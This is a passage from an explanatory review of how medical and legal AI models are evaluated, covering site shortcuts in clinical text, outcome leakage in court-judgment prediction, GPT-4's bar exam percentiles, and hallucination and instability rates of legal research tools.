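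In one comparison, prompted models did worse than a trained model on text from a new source. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* sorted patients' online messages into eight types of request. On 497 messages from a second platform, the F1 of a model trained on the first platform's messages fell by 9.8 points, from 0.680 to 0.582. The F1 of two prompted models, Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II, fell by about 20 points to 0.39. These were patients' messages, not clinical notes, and Qwen2.5-7B is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the result may not apply to those models in a hospital.

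It does illustrate a useful control. The prompted models had not trained on the first platform's labelled messages, so they could not have learned a shortcut there. Their large drops in performance suggest that the second platform's messages were harder to classify or fitted the categories less well, unless the researchers had adapted the prompt to the first platform.

Prompts can also contain knowledge specific to one hospital. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (August 2026) tested prompts written to remove patient-identifying details from one hospital's notes. The study used 100 notes from that hospital, so it doesn't show whether the hospital-specific additions would help elsewhere. A prompt tuned this way can fail at a new site for the same reasons as a fine-tuned model. Current evidence is too limited to say with confidence that prompted models transfer better than fine-tuned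 ones.

### Separating a site cue from other causes

A hospital needs to test a model on its own notes, but a poor result may come from something other than a shortcut, such as harder notes or different care. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* tested classifiers at two Boston hospitals. A classifier trained at Beth Israel Deaconess did well at Massachusetts General, but one trained at Massachusetts General did significantly worse at Beth Israel Deaconess. That pattern could arise without a shortcut if Beth Israel Deaconess had more varied records.

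The choice of score also matters. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tested models that write reports on brain-wave recordings. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 0.557 for a model trained at the test site and 0.359 for one trained elsewhere. BERTScore, which compares meaning, was 0.870 and 0.802 respectively. The two drops are not directly comparable because BERTScore tends to vary over a narrower range. Still, some of the loss in shared words probably reflects differences in house style rather than mistakes about patients.

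A better test for reliance on a site cue keeps the hospitals the same and changes only how often each one's notes have a positive label. The researchers behind *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* did this with SHAC. They trained classifiers on a mixture in which 50% of the Seattle notes and 20% of the Boston notes recorded drug use, so recognising a hospital's style helped to predict the label. In the test, they kept each hospital's share of the notes and the overall rate of drug use fixed, but varied the ratio

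α = P(drug use | Boston) / P(drug use | Seattle)

from its training value of 0.4 to as high as 10 in some mixtures. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that received the hospital *z* as a separate input during training and averaged over both hospitals when making a prediction:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z P(*y* | *x*, *z*) · P(*z*).

When α was below 0.4, the old association held even more strongly, and the ordinary classifier's AUPRC was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the other classifier's. At high values of α, the association reversed and the ordinary classifier's AUPRC was lower, by 0.02 to 0.04 with single words as input and by up to 0.06 with numerical representations from a language model. This crossover would be expected if the ordinary classifier relied on a site cue. Harder notes cannot easily explain it, because both classifiers labelled the same notes. Unfamiliar vocabulary cannot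 easily explain it either, because both had trained on notes from each hospital. The effect was small, though, and these were simple classifiers rather than large language models.

An editor could test a particular cue in a finished system by adding Seattle's empty template to Boston notes that don't mention tobacco. If the system then reports tobacco use, the template caused the error. The editor could also rewrite Seattle notes in Boston's format and wording without changing any facts, and have a clinician check them. Whatever accuracy the system regains had been lost because of format and wording. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as differences in patients, labelling rules or care.

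## Tribunal outcomes predicted from judgments already written

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case, so that people can decide whether to sue, settle or appeal. Most researchers take those facts from the court's published judgment, which the judges wrote after reaching their decision. Doctors, by contrast, write discharge notes before anyone knows whether the patient will return to hospital, so that outcome cannot influence what they write.

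Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* why the facts stated in a judgment differ from those available before the case was decided. Each side revises its account in reply to the other, witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and the judges settle whatever remains in dispute. The judges then describe only the facts relevant to the legal rules they applied. For instance, a statement that an employer "carried out a reasonable investigation" may look like background but could be the finding that decided the case.

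Write *b* for the documents that exist before the decision, *h* for what emerges at the hearing and *y* for the outcome. The judges' account of the facts, *j*, can depend on all three:

*j* = g(*b*, *h*, *y*).

A model trained on judgments learns to predict the outcome from text written after the case was decided, but a litigant needs a prediction from the documents available before the hearing. Outcome leakage is any information that is in the judgment because its writer already knew the outcome. The judgment also contains evidence from the hearing, which is legitimate to use but which the litigant doesn't have yet. If a model does worse on pre-hearing documents than on judgments, the reason could be the loss of the leaked information or the loss of the hearing evidence.

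### From published judgments to pending applications

Much of the early work concerned the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis et al., 2016) describes a simple classifier trained on word sequences and topics from 584 cases, half of them violations, that was right 79% of the time. The researchers had removed the Court's formal rulings from the text, but they accepted that the Court might have described the facts to suit its decision. They expected the effect to be limited, because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established and the parties rarely dispute its account.

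*The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that other researchers could not reproduce the result and that similar methods were less accurate on larger datasets. Neural networks trained on about 11,000 cases later reached 82%, but their input still came from judgments.

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, some with accuracy of 98% or 99%. Only 12 used data suitable for predicting future decisions, and seven of those used text. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that predicting verdicts from judgments gives no evidence that a model is useful in practice.

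When the Court asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account along with its questions, often years before it decides the case. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on these summaries and, for comparison, on the facts sections of the later decisions in the same cases. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, with sequences of up to five words as input; H-BERT, which processes each fact separately and combines the results; and Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. In every test, the training cases came from earlier years than the test cases.

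The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, first with the later facts sections and then with the earlier summaries.

| Year of decision | SVM | H-BERT | Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 → 64 | 82 → 66 | 82 → 58 |
| 2017 | 78 → 65 | 84 → 66 | 84 → 64 |
| 2018 | 78 → 66 | 83 → 67 | 86 → 64 |
| 2019 | 79 → 65 | 92 → 64 | 90 → 60 |
| 2020 | 62 → 61 | 56 → 60 | 57 → 57 |

From 2016 to 2019, scores were 11 to 30 points lower with the earlier documents. The two BERT models also lost nearly all their advantage over the SVM, so most of that advantage had come from information that the summaries did not contain.

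The facts sections were slightly longer than the summaries, but shortening them to match made little difference to the SVM's results. Medvedeva and colleagues took this as a sign that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. However, the summaries give only the applicant's side, while the later text also reflects the state's reply, so some of the loss must come from missing evidence. The document format may also have helped the classifier, because the "no violation" group included applications that the Court had rejected as inadmissible. If their facts came from a different type of document, a classifier could have recognised the type.

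The 2020 results remain unexplained. With the later facts sections, the models still recognised at least 90% of the cases without a violation but found only 38% to 46% of the violations. A cue that no longer predicted the outcome could cause such one-sided errors, as it did for BERT on HANS. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length, vocabulary, countries and format of the 2020 cases and found nothing unusual.

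### Separate claims in the Employment Tribunal

No comparable summaries exist for the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers over unfair dismissal, discrimination, unpaid wages and similar matters. Researchers can rarely obtain the forms in which the two sides first set out their cases. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for leakage in the wording of text drawn from the judgments.

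The dataset contained 13,253 judgments, which decided 33,158 claims. For each claim, a model had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or received an "other" result, such as an order for more evidence. The model was given a description of the claim in a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the case averaging about 80 tokens.

The summaries came from an earlier project, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), in which Xie, Steffek and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the facts from the tribunal's decisions and tried to exclude the outcome. DeepSeek wrote the claim descriptions and labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims. A human expert determined the outcomes of the other 1,128 claims, the test set, from the full judgments.

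Two law PhD students specialising in employment law then tried to predict the test outcomes from the same short texts as the models. They also marked any text that revealed the outcome. Between them they marked 289 of the claims (25.6%), so the attempt to exclude outcomes from the summaries had often failed. The true share may be higher, because they were told to look for explicitly revealed outcomes, not subtler hints.

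| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model, using three-word phrases | 62.27 |
| DeepSeek with five examples | 54 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek without examples | 47 |

The best model was far simpler than a language model. It used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more importance to phrases found in fewer texts.

The model's lead over the students is weak evidence of either legal skill or shortcut learning. Macro-F1 weights all three outcomes equally, although "other" makes up only 11.7% of the dataset. Someone who identified every win and loss correctly but never chose "other" would score only about 63. The model was also trained on over 32,000 labelled claims, from which it could learn how often each outcome occurs.

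All but one of the trained classifiers scored higher on the claims marked as leaking than on the rest. The exception used single words, so it could not distinguish a dismissed claim from a dismissed employee. Watson and colleagues conclude that the others exploited the leaks. This is plausible, but the marked claims may also have been easier to predict for other reasons. For example, the outcome of a claim filed years too late is easy to predict even without any mention of the result.

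### Three tests with 200 phrases

To test the model's reliance on leaks more directly, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek examine all 5,000 phrases. It flagged 200 that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then changed which phrases were available during training and testing.

| Phrases used in training | Phrases available in the test | Question | Macro-F1 |
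|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | Baseline | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | Are the flagged phrases enough? | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | Does the trained model rely on them? | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | Can a model do without them? | 61.62 |

A model restricted to the flagged phrases came within about six points of the full model. Always answering "loss" would score only about 22, so these phrases carry a lot of information. There is no comparison with 200 equally common phrases that DeepSeek had not flagged. If those also scored in the fifties, the result would mainly show that outcomes can be guessed from a few common phrases of any kind.

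The score is also higher than the marked leaks alone would easily explain. If the leaks were spread evenly across wins, losses and other results, a model that read the outcome correctly in the 25.6% of claims that were marked and guessed blindly on the rest could reach at most about 54. The flagged phrases therefore probably also help with some unmarked claims, either through hints that the students missed or through information that is not a leak.

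Removing the phrases only from the test data lowered the original model's score by 1.42 points, because it had learned to rely on them. Retraining the model without them reduced the drop from the baseline to 0.65 points. If these are differences in accuracy, they amount to about 16 and 7 of the 1,128 claims. Watson and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so chance could account for much of either difference.

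All three tests used phrase-counting models. The tests show how outcomes can leak into legal data, but they do not measure how much DeepSeek or another language model relies on the same phrases.

### Whether the flagged phrases are leaks

The conclusions also depend on DeepSeek's list. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged 30 sampled phrases, 20 of which DeepSeek had flagged as leaks. The professor agreed with DeepSeek on 53% of the phrases and the PhD candidate on 67%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 73%. Coin tosses would match DeepSeek on about 50% of the phrases, and calling every phrase a leak would match it on 67%.

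Some of the flagged phrases name the type of claim. The model treated "unauthorised deduction from" as a strong sign of a win, but "unauthorised deduction from wages" is the legal name for one kind of claim for unpaid money. If such claims succeed more often than others, a lawyer could properly use that fact to predict the outcome before the hearing. Removing the phrase discards legitimate evidence, and including it among the 200 overstates the effect of leakage.

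DeepSeek may also have missed many leaks. Watson and colleagues argue that their tests need wide coverage of the strongest cues more than a perfectly accurate list. But the reviewers saw only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had not flagged, which is too few to measure coverage. If 5% of those phrases revealed outcomes, 240 leaks would have remained after the removal, more than were on the list. Phrases also overlap, so removing "claimant failed to" achieves little if "the claimant failed" remains.

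Watson and colleagues take the small loss after retraining as a hopeful sign that models can find a useful signal once developers remove the obvious leaks, so judgments remain usable if researchers audit them first. But the retrained model may instead have found other leaks. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the text it used still came from judgments.

Deleting phrases also cannot undo the judges' selection of facts. If a judgment describes an employer's warnings and meetings in detail but barely mentions the employee's complaints, that emphasis may reveal who won even after the phrases are gone. Such effects could be large, judging by the human rights cases, where switching to earlier documents lowered performance by 11 to 30 points in most years. Removing the tribunal phrases lowered it by only 0.65. The courts and models differ, and missing evidence caused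 part of the larger drop, but the contrast still makes 61.62 an unsafe estimate of how well the model would forecast a pending claim.

Watson and colleagues' claim that performance is inflated has better support than their claim that the remaining signal is genuine. Whatever the flaws in the phrase list, a person could recognise an outcome in a quarter of the test claims. The size of the inflation is still unknown. Medvedeva and McBride note that developers may train on judgments if they test on documents from before the decision. Testing on a few hundred of the tribunal's original claim and response forms could therefore settle much of the argument, without the tens of thousands needed for training.

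Even then, the result would not cover every claim people file. Xie and colleagues started with 52,339 cases and removed those with one-page decisions, leaving 19,090. Many of the short decisions recorded a withdrawal or an employer's failure to respond. A worker deciding whether to file cannot know whether the case will end that way, so a model tested only on longer decisions may estimate the worker's chances wrongly.

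### Words with no legal meaning

Removing outcome phrases tests whether a model relies on words that give away the result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, tested whether models also react to text that should have no bearing on the outcome. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model had to predict from the facts which articles of the Convention were violated. On the advice of legal experts, they masked items such as a grammatical article, a preposition, a punctuation mark or a paragraph number, then checked whether the prediction changed.

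In one example, removing an opening square bracket changed Legal-BERT's prediction from no violation to violations of five articles. In another, removing the word "the" added a violation of Article 5 to the prediction. These edits did not change the legal content, so they are good evidence that irrelevant text can affect the model's output.

It is less clear how often this happens. Chen and colleagues write that irrelevant changes would alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but their results table shows changes in only 0.17% to 0.34% of predictions, depending on the type of edit. They do not reconcile the figures. The table may average over single edits, while 14.40% may be the share of cases in which at least one edit changed the judgment. At a rate of 0.22% per edit, about 70 independent attempts would change 14% of cases at least once. The larger figure would then come from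 a search over many edits, like the scores in MedFuzz.

Some other models were less stable than Legal-BERT. Removing a function word such as "the" or "of" changed 8.54% of predictions by Longformer, which can process longer documents, compared with 0.22% for Legal-BERT. Chen and colleagues halved Legal-BERT's rate to 0.11% by modifying it to give more weight to words that state who did what to whom.

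They also report that punctuation and function words dominated the 5% of words with the most influence on Legal-BERT's predictions. But these are the most common words in any text, and the influential words had much the same frequency distribution as the training text, as a random selection of words would. The edited examples are stronger evidence of a shortcut than this count.

A model could pass all these tests and still depend on leaked outcomes, because masking a comma does not remove sentences that reveal who won.

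### Cases decided later, and judgments a model has already read

Randomly splitting cases into training and test sets also differs from real forecasting, because the model can learn from decisions made after the one it has to predict. If a court changed its approach to overtime pay in 2018, a model could learn the new approach from 2019 judgments and apply it to a test case from late 2018, when a lawyer would have had almost no examples. Splitting by date avoids this by training the model on cases decided up to a certain day and testing it only on later ones.

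Related judgments cause a similar problem. Xie and colleagues explain that one tribunal dispute can produce separate judgments on liability, compensation and costs. Watson and colleagues kept all the claims from a judgment together in either the training or the test data, but they did not split the data by date. Unless they also grouped judgments by dispute, a model could be trained on a compensation ruling, which implies that the worker won, and tested on the earlier liability ruling from the same dispute.

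Splitting by date does not correct text written after the outcome, so the two safeguards have to be checked separately.

| Study | Input written before the decision | Test cases decided after the training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aletras and colleagues | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Medvedeva and colleagues, using summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Watson and colleagues | No | No |

Models tend to score lower on cases decided after those in their training data. Medvedeva and colleagues suggest that changes in society and in how courts interpret the law may be causes. A lawyer relying on old cases would also make mistakes, but the lower score is the relevant one for anyone who wants advice on a pending case.

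When a large language model is tested on past judgments, the relevant date is the end of its original training, not the date of the examples in the prompt. Tribunal judgments are public, so the training data may include the decision the model has to predict, just as it may include exam questions and their answers. The model may still reproduce the outcome after it has been removed from the prompt. Later appeals, news reports and legal commentary in the training data could also reveal the outcome, even if the judgment itself is missing.

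Watson and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised outcomes from its training data, but they did not test for this. DeepSeek's low scores do not suggest that it had memorised many, and the short summaries may have made individual cases hard to recognise. A newer model might recall more outcomes, as might the same model if the prompt included the parties' names. Testing on judgments issued after a model's training ended would largely remove the problem, provided the model could not search the web.

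It is safest to record each prediction before the court decides. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) built *JURI SAYS*, a public website that does this for the European Court of Human Rights. It makes predictions from the Court's early summaries and later displays them beside the decisions. Medvedeva and colleagues put its accuracy at around 70%, well below the scores of over 90% that many papers report for cases already decided.

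## Bar exam scores and real legal research questions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The researchers who ran the test called the result "a watershed moment", according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). A lawyer's research questions come without answer options, depend on the place and date, and sometimes rest on a mistake about the law. Many readers nonetheless took the score as a sign that the model could do legal work, because lawyers take this exam to qualify.

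### The people GPT-4 was compared with

The Uniform Bar Exam has a multiple-choice half, with 200 questions, and a written half, each worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The most common pass mark is 270.

The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile roughly matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam.

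Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile for other comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two groups, he assumed that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, and estimated its spread from pass rates in New York. If F(*s*) is the share of first-time takers who score below *s*, GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is

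(F(298) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270)) = (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45.

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but his own table assigns that percentile to a score of 300.

People who passed the exam are the right group for comparing the model with qualified lawyers, but everyone's percentile falls when the group excludes people who failed. An average first-time taker would be at only about the 28th percentile among those who passed. The model's estimated 15th percentile for essays is probably a little low, because Martínez excluded everyone with an essay score below 135, some of whom would have passed with a strong multiple-choice score.

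The essay score is also uncertain. The original researchers graded GPT-4's essays against sample good answers from Maryland, without the official scoring guide or the training that bar examiners receive. They did send blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose grades were as high or higher. An essay score nine points lower would have put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile among those who passed, but it would still have passed because its total was 28 points above the pass mark. According to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile.

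The multiple-choice result held up much better. Martínez measured an accuracy of 75.6% in 50 new runs, compared with 75.7% in the original test. But GPT-4 scored 70.9% when the prompt contained only an instruction and 79.5% when it included worked examples and other guidance. Among people who passed the exam, those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row of the table and only the people it is compared with change, so none of this is evidence of a shortcut. Testing whether the model can do legal research requires asking it different questions.

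### Questions for commercial research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three commercial products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GPT-4 had no database. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that RAG reduced false answers in the Westlaw product "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

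The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so they could not pick questions according to the results.

| Type of question | Number | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
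| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels can be charged with theft? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

Most of these questions differ from the bar exam in what a correct answer requires. The Uniform Bar Exam tests general principles rather than the law of any one state. A question about the Sixth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, may have a different answer in the Fifth. The 70 questions in that group also cover overturned cases and new developments, where a once-correct answer may now be wrong. For a false-premise question, the tool has to reject the user's assumption, whereas an exam candidate can normally rely on the facts given.

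Twenty of the questions came word for word from a bar exam preparation course. Even these were harder than on the exam, because the researchers graded the whole written answer and its citations instead of a multiple-choice answer.

They graded each answer in two steps. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no false statement. A correct answer was grounded if its main claims cited sources that supported them and applied to the question, misgrounded if the sources did not support the claims or did not apply, and ungrounded if the main claims had no citations. The researchers then combined these grades:

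- An accurate answer is correct and grounded.
- A hallucinated answer is incorrect or misgrounded.
- An incomplete answer is a refusal, or is correct but ungrounded.

A fourth person graded 48 answers using only the written rules and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. This definition of hallucination covers much more than invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a similarly broad standard, because a real citation is no help if the case comes from the wrong court or no longer applies.

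### Error rates by tool

The table shows results from March to May 2024. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which adapts the false-premise questions to Islamic law, gives the GPT-4 figures for accurate and hallucinated answers. The other GPT-4 figures and the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
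|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | about 45% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but for two of them this was in large part because they left more questions without a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often had no material to base an answer on. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers instructed it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

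Longer answers have more chances to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were independent and equally likely per word in both products, the extra length alone would raise the error rate from Lexis+ AI's 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length may explain a little under half of the difference. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines both whole answers and individual claims, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of length.

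False premises caused less trouble than the researchers had feared, and accuracy was highest on these questions, although there were only 22 and Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most. When asked for a case showing that a negligent government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional interference can. Some of the premises were absurd, as in the sunlight question, and subtler mistakes might be harder to catch. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without lawyers may cause more hallucinations by relying on popular misconceptions when they describe their problems, but it does not test this.

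Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose and say that they did not aim to estimate the rate across all legal queries, so their rates do not predict how often a lawyer will get a bad answer. GPT-4 got about 76% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right and answered 49% of the research questions accurately. The questions, the grading and the version of GPT-4 all differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable and the drop does not measure shortcut learning.

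### The same question asked twenty times

Asking each question once is enough to estimate a tool's average error rate, but it doesn't show whether the tool would give the same answer again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions from US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. It also changed the names so models would be less likely to recognise the case.

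The researchers asked each model which side should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical wording. They set the temperature to 0, which should make the output as consistent as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same side.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
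| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%). Its temperature is fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

These percentages are higher than the chance that a lawyer who asks twice will get two different answers because, as in MedFuzz, more attempts give more chances of a differing answer. If a model favours one side 95% of the time, it has a 64% chance of changing its answer at least once in 20 attempts, but two attempts will disagree only 9.5% of the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, many of the unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest.

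The variation in the model's answers does not necessarily indicate bad legal reasoning. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently, as the judges had. Variation would be more worrying on questions with a settled answer, but this study included none.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Claude was by far the most consistent model, but it agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance. This low agreement is partly reassuring about the test, because the summaries were taken from finished judgments and could have revealed who won, but apparently revealed very little.

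### What caused the errors

Asking a model the same question repeatedly isolates random variation, because the input never changes. A shortcut alone cannot explain why the same text produces two different answers. The exact source of the variation is unknown, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that it comes from small differences in how servers carry out and order their calculations.

For the commercial tools, the researchers could compare each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the preprint of the study by Magesh and colleagues, reports how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. A hallucination could have several causes.

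| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares of errors by each tool's error rate shows that poor retrieval affected about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors affected about 5% and 20%, respectively. Nearly all of the difference between the two products therefore came from how the model used the documents rather than from the search.

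Failed retrieval is the easiest cause to recognise. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The search may have matched similar wording. The language model could have answered correctly with the right source, which researchers could test by supplying that source by hand.

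Missing knowledge is a more likely explanation than shortcut learning for many invented citations. GPT-4, which had no database, made up a provision of a statute. A model that has never seen the relevant law can still produce text in the form of a citation because it has learned what citations look like. Its mistake is to answer at all, and it can make that mistake without a misleading cue. Counting every invented citation as shortcut learning would make the term almost meaningless.

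Outdated knowledge is harder to separate from a shortcut. For decades, US courts judged many abortion restrictions by whether they placed an "undue burden" on the patient. The Supreme Court abandoned that standard in 2022, but Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both gave it as current law. Lexis+ AI cited a real case that described the old standard. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the change, so its search had found the new law.

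The second error could be a shortcut. In text written before 2022, a question about abortion restrictions was a good cue for the answer "undue burden", but that has since changed. The model may also have misread the articles or received only parts of them. To check, a tester could give it the full articles and change only the standard they describe. If the model still answered "undue burden" whatever the articles said, it would be relying on the old association.

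Another possible shortcut is to treat any statement in a judgment as the court's view, which would often work because much of a judgment does state that view. In one case about a virtual world, the judgment described the defendant's promise to recognise users' intellectual property, and Westlaw reported that the court had recognised those rights. The published errors alone can't show whether the tool was following such a rule, but changing who makes the statement while keeping the rest of the judgment the same would.

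### Tests from 2026

These results all concern models and products from 2023 to early 2025. For this reason, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises readers in 2026 to treat the study of legal research tools with caution. A brief search found no independent repeat of that study on current versions of the products, and none of the 2026 studies in this section repeats the bar exam or the 20-answer test.

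The closest new evidence covers a narrower task. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested ten models on the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US judgments. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the case's holding (a short description of what it decided) is hidden, and the model has to choose the right holding from five. In a second version, Demir added a "none" option and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 items with a similar one from another case.

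The table shows six of the models. Jev and pplx-decider are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Accuracy on the original items | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
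| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate on the original items, so that test could not have shown a buyer that pplx-decider chose a wrong holding much more often than Gemini when the right one was missing.

The last column provides the control that was missing from the MedQA experiment with "None of the other answers". Jev had a low rate of wrong choices partly because it tended to answer "none" in general, which also led it to reject about a quarter of the correct holdings. Gemini did well on both measures, so it must have been better at distinguishing items with a correct holding from items without one.

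These results suggest a possible shortcut in which the model picks the holding worded most like the passage. As with the medical exam questions, they could also come from a tendency to avoid answering "none". Comparing the wrong choices with the wording of the passage would help distinguish these explanations. Lawyers' answers to the same items would show how many of the replacements were reasonable choices.

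Demir also tested whether the models had memorized the cases. Given only the citation, the strongest models chose the right holding about three-quarters of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But hiding names and citations in the full passage lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. The models had memorized many of the cases, but their accuracy on the full passage mostly did not depend on this. Similarly, inference models can use a premise even when the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label.

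The generative models tested were mostly small, ran at low reasoning settings and had no database to search, so the test does not measure the error rates of current research products. Larger models with a good search tool might do considerably better.

However, newer models do not necessarily invent fewer citations. Demir cites *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline. GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

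Such errors still reach judges. By October 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count also rises when more people use the tools and when courts check more filings, so it does not measure how often the tools make errors. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support, an error that a search for nonexistent cases would miss.

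## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recorded what people decided after talking to a chatbot, whereas the tests of legal research tools graded only the tools' answers. In their randomised study, 1,298 adults in the UK read invented medical scenarios, imagined themselves as the patient and decided what care they needed. Participants with a chatbot chose no better than those without one, although the same models did much better when given the scenarios directly.

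### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. Every scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

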